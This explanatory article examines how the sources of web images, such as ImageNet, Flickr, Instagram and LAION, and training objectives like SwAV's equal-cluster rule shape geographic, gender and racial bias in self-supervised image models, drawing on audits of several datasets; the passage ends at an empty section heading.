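# How the source of web images shapes bias in self-supervised image models, and what reduces it

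## How image models learn without labels, and what bias means here

Self-supervised learning means training a model on unlabeled data by having it solve a task built from the data itself. For image models, the data are usually pictures from the internet, often hundreds of millions of them, and a program can create the tasks and check the answers without human help. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes early tasks in which a model colored a black-and-white photograph, identified the angle of a rotated picture or put shuffled pieces back in order. Researchers use such tasks because solving them requires the model to learn about shape, texture and scene, which is useful for other work.

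Developers like self-supervised learning because labels are slow and expensive to produce, while images are nearly free. It also makes the choice of images matter a great deal. Without labels to mark what is important, a model trains mostly on whatever is common in the collection. The collections come from search engines, photo-sharing sites, social networks and general web crawls, each with its own users, rules and rankings.

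### Two views of one picture

Most current methods start by making two altered copies, called views, of one photograph, say of a dog on a beach. Each view is a different random crop, which may also be flipped, recolored or blurred. The model turns each view into an embedding, the list of numbers by which it represents an image. (The largest model in *DINOv3*, a 2025 technical report from Meta by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, uses lists of 4,096 numbers.) Training then adjusts the model until the two embeddings are alike. One view may contain an ear and some sand and the other the whole dog, so the embeddings can be alike only if they record something that survives cropping and recoloring. In practice that tends to be the object and its setting. After many millions of pictures, similar images have similar embeddings.

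People choose the alterations, and in doing so they assume that some features of an image don't matter. Heavy recoloring, for example, teaches a model to discount color, which is a problem when color is needed to tell two spices apart.

A model could match the different views of each picture perfectly by giving every picture the same list of numbers, but it would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and methods differ largely in how they prevent it.

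Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, keep the model from giving every picture the same embedding by pulling the embeddings of two views of one picture together and pushing them away from the embeddings of other pictures. In SimCLR, the other pictures are the rest of the training batch. The method treats them all as different, even when two pictures each show a dog on a beach.

Clustering and self-distillation methods don't use such counterexamples. SwAV, a clustering method, assigns each view to unlabeled groups that form during training, and the model learns to predict one view's assignment from the other view. DINO, a self-distillation method, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network with the same design. The teacher's internal settings are a slowly moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives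 small ones, so the student has to infer the whole scene from a fragment. Two small corrections to the teacher's output keep the networks from collapsing to the same output for every image.

Masked prediction needs only one copy of the picture. The program hides a large part of it, and the model fills in the missing patches from the visible ones. Masked Autoencoders (MAE) is the standard example. Scardecchia notes that such methods tend to capture less of a picture's meaning than methods that compare views, and usually need more training on the final task to perform comparably.

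The boundaries between families of self-supervised methods are loose. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) groups clustering with distillation, whereas *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey, has a broader "non-contrastive" family. DINOv3 combines self-distillation on whole images with masked prediction on patches. The choice of method still affects the result. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a DINO-type model and an MAE-type model on the same two billion web images. The MAE-type model did better on questions about text and charts and worse on other kinds of question. A skew found in one model may therefore be weaker or stronger in another trained on the same images.

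### One backbone, many uses

The first, general stage of training is called pretraining. It produces a backbone, a model whose embeddings other developers reuse. Suppose a charity wants an app that names household objects for blind people. It has a few thousand labeled photographs, far too few to train a good model from scratch, so it downloads a backbone and adapts it.

The charity can adapt the model with a linear probe. It leaves the backbone frozen, converts its photographs into embeddings and trains a simple classifier on them. Researchers also use linear probes to test embeddings, because a classifier this simple can succeed only if the embeddings already hold the information it needs. Alternatively, the charity can fine-tune the backbone by continuing to train it on the labeled examples. Fine-tuning takes more computation and can change what the embeddings record.

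A backbone is meant to be reused in this way. Siméoni and colleagues report that a single frozen DINOv3 model matches or beats specialized systems at several tasks, including detecting and outlining objects. They also compressed the largest model, which has about seven billion parameters, into a family of smaller ones for ordinary use. Goyal, Duval and colleagues observe in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) that people can apply such models off the shelf in ways that are hard to anticipate.

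Reusing one backbone across many applications also spreads its mistakes. If a backbone gives a charcoal stove and a flowerpot nearly the same embedding, a linear probe cannot distinguish them, and the confusion appears in every application that uses the frozen model. The developers of those applications did not choose the pretraining images and often have no access to them. Fine-tuning may fix the problem if the labeled examples include charcoal stoves. A backbone can also influence later models. The DINOv3 team, for example, used DINOv2 embeddings to choose DINOv3's training images.

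### Where the pictures come from

An image source is the place and procedure from which pretraining images come. The procedure deserves as much attention as the place.

ImageNet was for years the default image collection. Its creators took categories from WordNet, an English lexical database that groups nouns by meaning, and searched for them on several image search engines and the photo site Flickr. To widen the results, they added synonyms from the parent category and translated the queries into other languages. Image search was only about 10% accurate, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), so paid workers on Mechanical Turk checked the candidates against a definition of each category. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most researchers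 use a subset of about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query fixed a picture's proposed label in ImageNet before any person looked at it. A developer who later discards the labels still has a set of pictures that those labels selected. The language of the query also affects which pictures are selected. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and in Hindi and got visibly different pictures. ImageNet's translated queries reduce this problem, but they still start from an English list of things to look for.

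Flickr collections can avoid search words altogether. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built a pretraining set without labels or search engines from YFCC100M, a set of about 100 million Flickr pictures and videos. They kept the 17 million pictures with the most permissive license, discarded broken and single-color files, and used detectors to remove pictures of people, which left six million. Then they allowed at most 80 pictures per photographer, had annotators check the sample by hand, and ended with about 1.4 million. Apart from the exclusion of people and personal information, the content of the set depends on what Flickr's users chose to photograph and upload. The collection leans toward the United States, Europe and Japan, and Asano and colleagues warn that it is "by no means bias-free".

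Instagram supplies far more images. Goyal and colleagues trained their SEER models on one billion random public Instagram images from outside the European Union, without filtering them. Such a collection is called uncurated because nobody selected the images by content, though the platform may already have moderated them. The DINOv3 team began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts that had passed the platform's moderation. They grouped the images by similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, which gave a core set of 1,689 million. They then added Instagram images that resembled pictures in existing research datasets, along with some of the research datasets themselves. One training step in ten used only ImageNet pictures, so ImageNet's word list can still considerably influence a model described as "trained on Instagram".

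General web crawls are the broadest source. LAION, a German non-profit, started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It extracted image links along with the alternative text that site owners write to describe each image, then used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to discard pairs that did not match. The first release, in 2021, had 400 million pairs, and the 2022 release had more than five billion. LAION made these sets for models that learn from captions, but a developer can drop the captions and keep the images, as Fan and colleagues did with MetaCLIP, a comparable web collection. Even without the captions, the text still affects which images are included, because LAION's set excludes pictures that had no description or that CLIP could not match to their description.

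Training without labels removes one source of harm. The larger ImageNet once had slurs among its category names, and Goyal and colleagues note that a later clean-up removed 2,702 of about 2,800 categories of people. A self-supervised model never receives such names or annotators' mistakes. But it still learns from the pictures, and search engines, photographers and filters determined which pictures were included. Asano and colleagues name search-engine scraping and the choice of 1,000 categories as ImageNet's main sources of bias, and both shaped the dataset before training began.

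### Three things called bias

Researchers use "bias" for at least three different findings, and a kitchen stove can illustrate them all.

**Under-representation** means that a group or category makes up a smaller share of a collection than of a stated reference population. The reference population must be stated because the result can depend on it. Two billion people cook with polluting fuels and technologies, according to allAfrica's *655 Million People Still Living Without Electricity* (2026). A collection whose stoves are nearly all steel ranges therefore under-represents wood and charcoal stoves relative to the world's households, but perhaps not relative to the households of Flickr users.

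Deliberately collecting photographs from more regions helps, up to a point. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph everyday objects. The stoves in these photographs were more varied than ImageNet's and looked more used, and the one- and two-burner models came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia. But too few stove pictures arrived until the team clarified the term as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". That wording leaves out wood fires, so even this collection probably misses much of how those two billion people cook.

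**Stereotyped association** means that the embeddings place a social group closer to one set of concepts than to another. For example, pictures of stoves might lie closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men. More balanced sampling of stoves would not necessarily remove the association. The World Health Organization notes that cooking falls mostly to women and children, so a collection that mirrored the world exactly would also pair stoves with women. Depending on the use, the association might be harmless, as in an app that names objects, or harmful, as in one that guesses a person's occupation.

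The association is harder to measure than to define. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes a small test of a model trained on both text and images. For pictures of florists and preschool teachers whose gender was unclear, roughly 70–80% of the nearest reference pictures showed women, compared with close to zero for construction workers. But the reference women were mostly indoors in service settings and the reference men mostly outdoors doing physical work, so the model may have matched the scenes rather than gender. The same problem arises with stoves, which are nearly always pictured in kitchens.

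**An accuracy gap** appears in a model's results when it is right more often for one group of people or places than for another. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP recognized 95% of stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia. The small stoves came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia, however, so gaps in a collection's coverage don't necessarily explain gaps in accuracy. Labels can also affect measured accuracy. In Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from homes of different incomes around the world, some labels follow an object's use. DeVries and colleagues mention that a "refrigerator" in a poorer home may be a set of pots for keeping things cool, so a model that answers "pot" counts as wrong.

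In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) checked whether categories with more training pictures in ImageNet had higher accuracy on Dollar Street, and found only weak correlations, below 0.25. Unusual texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting had more to do with the errors in poorer homes. However, they counted pictures only for whole categories, which does not show, for example, how many of the training stoves were charcoal stoves. Under-representation within a category could therefore still cause the errors.

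### Models trained with captions

Much of the evidence on social bias in vision comes from image-caption models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with web text. Training gives an image and its own caption similar embeddings and pushes the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart. If web pages tend to caption a man at a stove as a chef and a woman at the same stove as a mother, an image-caption model is trained directly on that difference. A purely visual model is trained only on pixels, so it could learn the association only if the two kinds of picture also differ visibly in some other way.

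The usual tests for bias rely on text, which widens the measured difference between image-only models and models that also process text. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) measures gender association by the similarity between image and text embeddings, and an image-only model has no text embeddings. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) audits versions of DINOv2 to which developers have added text steering, so that a written prompt directs the model to part of an image. With steering at zero, every prompt produced the same heatmap, so the measured difference between prompts was exactly zero, and the racial contrasts grew as the steering became stronger. The prompted associations therefore depend on the text component. The original backbone may still be biased, because a prompt-based test cannot detect bias in a model that ignores prompts.

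Captions also affect how models improve with size. When Fan and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same two billion images, the image-caption models largely stopped improving on question-answering tests beyond about three billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and pulled ahead on average at five billion. The experiment didn't examine social bias, but it suggests how to read the rest of the literature. Findings about which pictures a web crawl contains apply to both kinds of model, since both can learn from the same crawl. A stereotyped association in CLIP is weaker evidence about an image-only model like DINOv3, because the association may have come from the captions.

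## Audits of image collections: who and what is over- and under-represented

Researchers audit an image collection by counting the pictures from each country, the people who appear in them, and the things around those people. These counts show what a model could have learned, but not how well it will perform. For example, ImageNet's category counts were only weakly related to accuracy on Dollar Street.

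### How skew gets in

A photograph goes through several steps before it enters a training set. Somebody takes it, uploads it and makes it public. A developer picks a platform, and often countries, languages or search words. A search engine may rank the results, and software discards some of the pictures. People and places can drop out at every step, and the losses compound.

Under-representation begins with unequal access to cameras and the internet. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched Flickr for the name of every African country and compared four of them with European countries of similar population. Sierra Leone and Switzerland each have between eight and nine million people, but the search returned 7,303 pictures with location tags for Sierra Leone and 129,518 for Switzerland, almost 18 times as many. Countries with more internet users and larger economies generally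 had more pictures. GDP had a higher correlation with the number of pictures (0.60) than internet use did (0.47), but the GDP correlation was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.16).

The people who post pictures of a place may not live there. Naggita and colleagues compared the location tags of 2,000 pictures per country with the home each photographer gave on Flickr. Visitors had taken about 2.7 times as many pictures of Sierra Leone as locals had, and more than four times as many of Djibouti. Locals had taken most of the pictures of Switzerland. The method counts emigrants visiting home as foreigners, so it probably overstates the gap somewhat. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) estimate that visitors took most of the pictures in about 47% of the 196 countries in YFCC100M, the Flickr collection from which PASS comes.

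Naggita and colleagues paid workers to answer six yes-or-no questions about each picture. The answers for Africa and Europe were nearly identical, although the researchers had expected more nature pictures from Africa. On both continents, about 90% of the pictures showed public places and 78% showed the outdoors. These questions are too coarse to detect stereotypes, since a street market and a shopping mall are both public places. But the answers do show that African home interiors are scarce because there are fewer pictures of Africa overall. If about 10% of each country's pictures show private places, Flickr has some 700 of them for Sierra Leone and nearly 13,000 for Switzerland.

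Licenses and laws exclude more images. About 80% of the pictures in the African searches carried Flickr's default license, "All Rights Reserved", so developers who respect licenses can use only about a fifth of them. Meta left images from the European Union out of its SEER collection to comply with EU privacy law.

Search words also cause errors. Of the location-tagged pictures returned for "Chad", 55% came from the United States and only 5% from Chad, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. DeVries and colleagues point out that an English word list leaves out clothes, festivals and household items that have no English name.

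Language affects which countries are represented even in image collections that aren't built from search queries. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) traced captioned web images to countries through the place names in the captions. South America accounted for 1.8% of the English captions that named a place and 26.4% of the Spanish ones. Adding languages changes the mix of countries but still leaves it uneven. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared English captions from Wikipedia with captions in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The US share was 20.0% in the English sample and 8.5% in the non-English sample, but the world's ten largest economies still made up more than half of the latter.

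Search engines then rank what they find. DeVries and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in which image search results for occupations exaggerated gender stereotypes and showed too few women. Ranking is hard to avoid even when people deliberately try to fill gaps in a collection. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures from their own communities, and those people also used web search. Search engines rely partly on image classifiers, so the pictures that classifiers recognize worst may also be the hardest to find. Automatic filters come last, and they may also remove some kinds of images more than others.

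### Telling collections apart

If the way images are collected matters, collections from different sources should look different. In 2011 Torralba and Efros proposed a test of this called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier has to name the collection a picture came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with far larger collections. They trained a classifier on a million pictures each from YFCC100M, Conceptual Captions (captioned images from the wider web) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl). It named the correct collection for 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a machine-learning background, who could browse labeled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

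The classifier still scored 68.4% when Liu and He shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, which suggests that it did not rely only on technical traces such as JPEG compression. Memorization of the training pictures also seems unlikely to explain the result, because accuracy on new pictures fell to chance when they randomly divided one collection into three fake ones. The source itself seems to matter, since the score dropped from 84.7% to 62.8% when LAION, which also comes from Common Crawl, replaced YFCC100M. The volunteers noted some possible differences, associating the Flickr pictures with people and scenery, and DataComp with products on white backgrounds.

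The same test works on a self-supervised model. Liu and He froze a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet without labels, then trained a linear probe on its embeddings to identify which of three collections an image came from. The probe scored 76.2%, although the autoencoder had not been trained on any of the three. Its embeddings therefore hold information about an image's source, even though its training did not require this.

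Researchers disagree about what the score means. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) applied the test to transformed pictures and concluded that structure and semantics (roughly, the shapes in a picture and its subject matter) are key to telling collections apart. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) objects that researchers have mostly assumed, without checking, that high accuracy reflects meaningful differences in content. In principle, two collections could show the same subjects in different photographic styles and still be easy to tell apart.

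The test only compares collections with one another, so a developer can't use it to find out who is missing from all of them. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) explains that comparing a collection with the real visual world would require a dataset of that world, which could itself be biased.

### Under-represented compared with what?

Counting by group partly avoids this difficulty, because outside sources such as censuses have figures for groups. The usual measure is a group's share of the collection divided by its share of a reference population. A ratio of 1 means the group appears in proportion, and a ratio below 1 means it is under-represented.

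Open Images contains about nine million images with open licenses. Shankar and colleagues traced roughly two million of them to a country. India supplied 2% of the traced images but has about 18% of the world's people, so it had about one-ninth (0.11) of the images that proportional sampling would give. The United States supplied 32% and has a little over 4% of the world's people, so it had about 7.5 times its proportional share.

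The result depends on the reference. Suppose, with invented figures, that India had 10% of the world's internet users and 2% of Flickr's users. Its ratio would be 0.11 against world population, 0.2 against internet users and 1 against Flickr users. The choice of reference determines how many of the earlier steps count as part of the bias. A ratio of 1 against Flickr users would mean that the collector sampled Flickr evenly and that the skew arose before anyone uploaded a picture.

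Which of two countries is less well represented can depend on whether pictures are counted per person or per dollar of GDP, though few people would choose GDP as a standard of fairness. In the Flickr searches, Switzerland has about 17 times as many pictures per person as Sierra Leone, but Sierra Leone has about 11 times as many per dollar of GDP.

For a backbone meant for use anywhere, world population is a sensible reference for pictures of people but a poor one for pictures of beaches, since landlocked countries have no seaside. Basu and colleagues therefore used a separate reference for each of eight things, such as the number of houses, cars or hotels in each country. They called a country under-represented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its real share, and over-represented if it was more than one and a half times its real share. They found that 47.5% of countries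 were under-represented in pictures of houses, and 70.8% were over-represented in pictures of jewelry. These percentages count every country equally, so they don't show how many people live in the under-represented ones.

### Counting countries

Shankar and colleagues' early counts are still the most often cited for ImageNet. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures whose country they could identify came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. In Open Images, six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. DeVries and colleagues mapped ImageNet, Open Images and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, against world population density. All three had few pictures from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia.

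Both teams could locate only some of the pictures. Shankar and colleagues used web addresses and surrounding text, and located a smaller share of ImageNet than of Open Images. DeVries and colleagues used Flickr's records, so their maps leave out every picture that ImageNet took from search engines. The geographic imbalance is so large that moderate errors would not reverse it, but the exact percentages describe only the pictures that were easiest to locate.

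Basu and colleagues worked on a larger scale with three image-caption collections: DataComp, Conceptual Captions and the English part of Re-LAION, a safety-cleaned release of LAION's data. For each of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a wedding dress, they sampled up to a million captions containing the word. A language model picked out the place names and used a geographical database to assign each to a country, which is difficult because places in different countries can share a name, such as Cambridge in England and in Massachusetts. A separate classifier discarded pictures that didn't show the thing. On 5,000 captions the team labeled by hand, the location step had a precision of 91% and a recall of 93%.

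The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48.0% of the pictures whose location could be identified. African countries made up 3.8%, about 0.2 times their share of world population. A country's share of the pictures followed the size of its economy far more closely than its population. In Re-LAION, the correlation was 0.84 with total GDP, 0.34 with the number of internet users and 0.26 with population. Nayeem and Rafiei searched the text of five collections for country and city names and also found a strong correlation with GDP share, 0.78 on average.

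The two 2026 audits agree less on individual countries' shares. In Conceptual Captions, Nayeem and Rafiei put Iceland first, with 10.24% of the captions they could link to a country, just ahead of the United States. Basu and colleagues put the United States and the United Kingdom first in the same collection. Both could be right because one team counted captions about 20 things and the other used captions in general. But Nayeem and Rafiei matched names against a fixed list, and a simpler version of that method did poorly when Basu and colleagues tested it. The finding that rich countries dominate is therefore more reliable than any one country's percentage.

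A larger problem is that 55.1% of the sampled captions in Re-LAION gave no location. The share was 16.8% for hotels but 83.0% for kitchens. Estimates of where the kitchens are therefore rest on about one caption in six, even though kitchens are where differences in income are easy to see. If a developer drops the captions, later auditors can't use them to locate any of the images.

Having many pictures of a country also doesn't guarantee variety. Basu and colleagues found that Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but that its pictures are less varied, with many mountains, bridges and scenic views. Across countries, the number of pictures correlated moderately with their variety (0.54). Country totals can also hide gaps within a country. For *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) wanted equal numbers of faces from each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories,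 but Wikimedia Commons had too few for several of them, including Mizoram, Tripura and Ladakh.

### People and what surrounds them

Audits of people in image collections also examine how they appear, including who is in the foreground and with which objects. To check this, Wang and colleagues built REVISE, a tool that takes a collection and its annotations and lists unusual patterns in objects, people and places. In COCO, men took up 27% of the picture on average and women 14%. People with darker skin tended to be smaller and farther from the center. Women appeared more often with furniture and appliances, and men with vehicles and sports equipment.

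Many of these findings are co-occurrence counts, which record how often two things appear in the same picture but can miss how they relate. In Open Images, men and women appear with organs (the instrument) about equally often. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between person and organ, scaled by the size of each, and found that it differed between men and women. The men were usually playing the organ, while the women were often just in the same room.

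REVISE can only analyze what somebody has labeled, and some labels are guesses. Among people in Open Images who were too small for their gender to be visible, annotators marked 69% as male, especially on sports fields and in parks. Collections for self-supervised learning usually lack such labels, so the auditor has to create them.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity of people in an image-caption collection, covering the 90.7% of its pictures that were still online when the team downloaded it. A detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software and people no longer agree reliably about gender. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. Three models that process both images and text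 then labeled a sample of several million boxes. The team kept almost exclusively the boxes on which all three agreed and used them to train two classifiers, one for gender and one for race or ethnicity, which labeled the rest.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. Both appeared in 17% of the pictures. The classifier labeled the people in about 28% of the boxes as White, roughly four times the share it labeled as Black, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear label for race or ethnicity, so people labeled White made up more than half of the boxes with a clear label.

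Girrbach and colleagues then selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole collection. Men's share was 57% higher in the selected pictures than in the whole collection, and Black people's was 51% higher. The share of people labeled Middle Eastern was about three times as high, while White and East Asian people's shares were 22% lower.

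An image-only model could learn this association only from visible differences, for example if many of the crime-related pictures were police photographs. The labels may also affect the result. The race and ethnicity classifier was trained on pictures whose captions contained related keywords, such as country names. If many of those were news pictures, the classifier might have learned some features of news photography as well as people's appearance.

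Gender imbalance in these image collections predicts much of the gender bias in models trained on this kind of data. For 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women in pictures whose captions used the word, leaving out pictures that showed both men and women. They then measured whether CLIP models trained on LAION-400M placed each word closer to pictures of women or of men, and how often Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related LAION data, produced a woman when the prompt contained the word. In a linear fit, the share of women in the captioned pictures accounted for 57–71% of the variation in CLIP, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion.

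The number is a share of the variation between words, not of the total bias. A model that doubled every gender gap in its data would fit a straight line just as well as one that copied the gaps exactly. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation comes from indirect associations, nonlinear effects and the training process. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. Since both kinds of model learn from captions, the fit is weak evidence about image-only models.

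The labels also limit precision. Two people labeled 648 of the pictures by hand. On race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.638, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654, so the classifier did about as well as a person, but people often disagree about race from a photograph. The classifier never confused men with women in this check, but it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, and it had no category for people who are neither.

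### Collections that outsiders can't inspect

Girrbach and colleagues could do this work because LAION publishes its links. Meta's Instagram collections are private, and what is known about them comes from Meta. Goyal and colleagues checked a random sample of 10 million of the billion pictures used to train SEER. They found pictures from 192 countries and a mix of genders, and concluded that random Instagram images "naturally represent the geographic and demographic diversity of the world".

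A count of the countries in an image collection shows that each one appears at least once, not that it appears in proportion. YFCC100M covers 196 countries but still heavily over-represents the United States. Goyal and colleagues published each country's share of their Instagram sample but did not compare these shares with a reference population. If the reference were Instagram's users outside the EU, a random sample would be close to proportional almost automatically, at least for users who post often and publicly. World population is a much harder standard, and the collection does not meet it because it excludes the EU, which has some 450 million people.

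The number 192 is also puzzling, because only 166 of the United Nations' 193 member states are outside the EU. The count presumably includes territories, or pictures that users from elsewhere took inside the EU. Anyone with access to the data could check this quickly. SEER is more accurate across regions and groups than models trained on ImageNet, but its accuracy doesn't show how many pictures came from each place.

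When a collection is private, outsiders can't check how many of the stoves it shows burn charcoal or how many of its pictures of Kenya were taken by Kenyans. Basu and colleagues expect some overlap between the public collections they studied and the closed ones behind commercial models, but they can't say how far their findings carry over. They ask builders to record where pictures come from when they collect them. Even public datasets often lack this information. Nayeem and Rafiei reviewed the documentation of 16 resources, 11 of them text benchmarks, and found that only five came with source or location data that an outsider could use for an audit.

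## How the training objective treats rare kinds of image

Two models trained on the same pictures can represent a rare kind of image very differently. A picture affects a model only through the training objective, the rule that scores the model's output and so determines how training adjusts it. A developer therefore can't predict how well a model will represent charcoal stoves just from knowing that the collection has 500 pictures of them.

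### Clusters of equal size

SwAV, the clustering method behind Meta's SEER models, is a useful place to start because its objective controls the sizes of groups directly. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*. SwAV keeps a list of K prototypes, each a point in the embedding space that stands for one cluster, and training adjusts the prototypes along with the model. For each picture, the model produces embeddings z₁ and z₂ of two views. SwAV compares each embedding with the prototypes to get a code q, which records how strongly the view belongs to each cluster. It also calculates the probability that the model gives to each cluster k:

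pₖ = exp(z · cₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z · cⱼ / τ)

Here cₖ is the prototype of cluster k, and z · cₖ is larger when the embedding lies closer to that prototype. The constant τ controls how sharply the probabilities favor the nearest prototypes. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is then

L = ℓ(z₁, q₂) + ℓ(z₂, q₁), with ℓ(z, q) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

Each view's embedding therefore has to predict the other view's code.

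On its own, this loss would allow collapse, because a model that put every picture in one cluster would always predict correctly. SwAV prevents this by requiring the codes to divide the pictures equally among the clusters. The codes for a batch form a table with a row for each of the K clusters and a column for each of the B pictures. Every row must sum to 1/K and every column to 1/B. An algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn until both conditions roughly hold, and Caron and colleagues found three rounds were enough.

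Splitting a collection equally among clusters can force a rare kind of image to share a cluster with common ones. Suppose 500 of a collection's 10,000 images show charcoal stoves. With 10 clusters of 1,000 images each, the charcoal stoves can fill at most half of one, so they have to share it with at least 500 other images. The model can then predict clusters perfectly without distinguishing the charcoal stoves from the rest of their cluster. With 100 clusters of 100 images each, the charcoal stoves can fill five clusters. In general, with K equal clusters, a kind of image can fill one only if it makes up at least 1/K of the collection. Even then, the model may group stoves by something other than fuel, such as how dark the picture is.

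Real training differs from this example in two ways. The assignments are soft, so a picture can belong partly to several clusters, and SwAV makes them batch by batch instead of sorting the whole collection at once. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained on a billion Instagram images with about 16,000 clusters and batches of 8,192 pictures, so each cluster received weight equal to about half a picture per batch. A kind of image that makes up one picture in 100,000 would appear in only about one batch in twelve. In the other eleven, a cluster that had specialized in it would get the same total weight, all from other pictures. Having many clusters therefore probably doesn't protect the rarest kinds.

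The example may also exaggerate the harm from sharing a cluster. Caron and colleagues trained SwAV on ImageNet with between 300 and 100,000 prototypes, one per cluster. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of similar size, so with 300 clusters, each cluster had to contain images from more than one category. Accuracy was still 72.8%, against 73.9% with 3,000 clusters. They suggest that the prototypes mostly help the model to tell pictures apart and don't have to correspond to categories. But the test doesn't show what happens to a rare category, because ImageNet has none.

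### Why small models may miss rare concepts

Goyal and colleagues suggest in their 2022 SEER paper that an undersized network trained on random web pictures may learn only the most common concepts. One reason to expect this is that the loss is an average over pictures. In the collection of 10,000, lowering the loss by 0.1 on each of the 9,500 common pictures reduces the total by 950. To reduce the total as much, the loss on each of the 500 charcoal stove pictures would have to fall by 1.9. A network that can't fit everything will therefore mostly fit the common pictures, and the equal-cluster rule may add to the problem.

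This is still a conjecture. In the 2021 experiments, the advantage of pretraining on Instagram over training from scratch on ImageNet grew with network size. That is consistent with the idea, but the explanation offered was that large networks trained from scratch overfit ImageNet, which is relatively small. A direct test would compare small and large models on common and rare kinds of image separately.

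### The same preference in other methods

SwAV explicitly favors equal groups, and other methods have a similar preference. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proved that SwAV, MSN and VICReg are variants of k-means, a standard procedure that sorts data into K groups so that each item lies close to its group's average. SimCLR is too, under some further assumptions. K-means works best when the groups are about the same size, so all of these methods favor features that divide the pictures evenly, even if a feature that divides them unevenly would better describe what they show.

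Assran and colleagues demonstrated the effect by pasting a handwritten digit into the top left corner of small gray photographs. The photographs' categories were balanced, but the most common digit appeared about three times as often as the rarest. They trained a version of MSN that lets the developer choose the expected group sizes. With equal sizes, the model discarded the digit, and pictures with similar embeddings had different digits. With sizes that matched the digits' real frequencies, pictures with similar embeddings had the same digit. If a threefold difference can have this effect, an embedding could also lose whether a stove burns charcoal and instead capture a more evenly distributed feature, such as whether the stove is in close-up.

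The researchers then tested how methods respond to unbalanced batches. All the models trained on ImageNet without labels, and they used the labels only to choose the pictures for each batch. Balanced batches drew on 960 categories, while unbalanced batches drew on eight for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. Every picture had the same overall chance of selection in both conditions, so only the grouping differed.

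With unbalanced batches, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 percentage points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. It barely changed for the masked autoencoder MAE (0.1 points) and for data2vec (0.8). MAE reconstructs each image separately, so other images don't affect its loss. The data2vec result is more informative because its design is similar to MSN's, except that it doesn't calculate statistics across the batch, which suggests that those statistics cause the sensitivity to unbalanced batches.

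The size of the drop is a poor guide to web collections, because a random batch of Instagram pictures contains far more than two kinds of thing. Also, no category in that experiment was rare over the whole of training. The experiment on iNaturalist 2018 is closer to real conditions, with about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some much easier to photograph than others. Replacing the objective's assumption of equal groups with the true frequencies raised accuracy on the species task from 29.1% to 32.1%. Assuming a generic skewed distribution raised it to 30.1%. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the rare species gained most.

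A wrong guess about the distribution can greatly reduce accuracy. When Assran and colleagues used the generic skewed distribution for pretraining on ImageNet, which is nearly balanced, accuracy on the species task fell from 41.9% to 22.0%. A developer with a billion unlabeled pictures doesn't know how often each kind of image occurs, though captions or hashtags may help to estimate this. Developers can instead make the collection fit the objective, as the DINOv3 team did by sampling evenly across groups of similar images.

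### Crops and backgrounds

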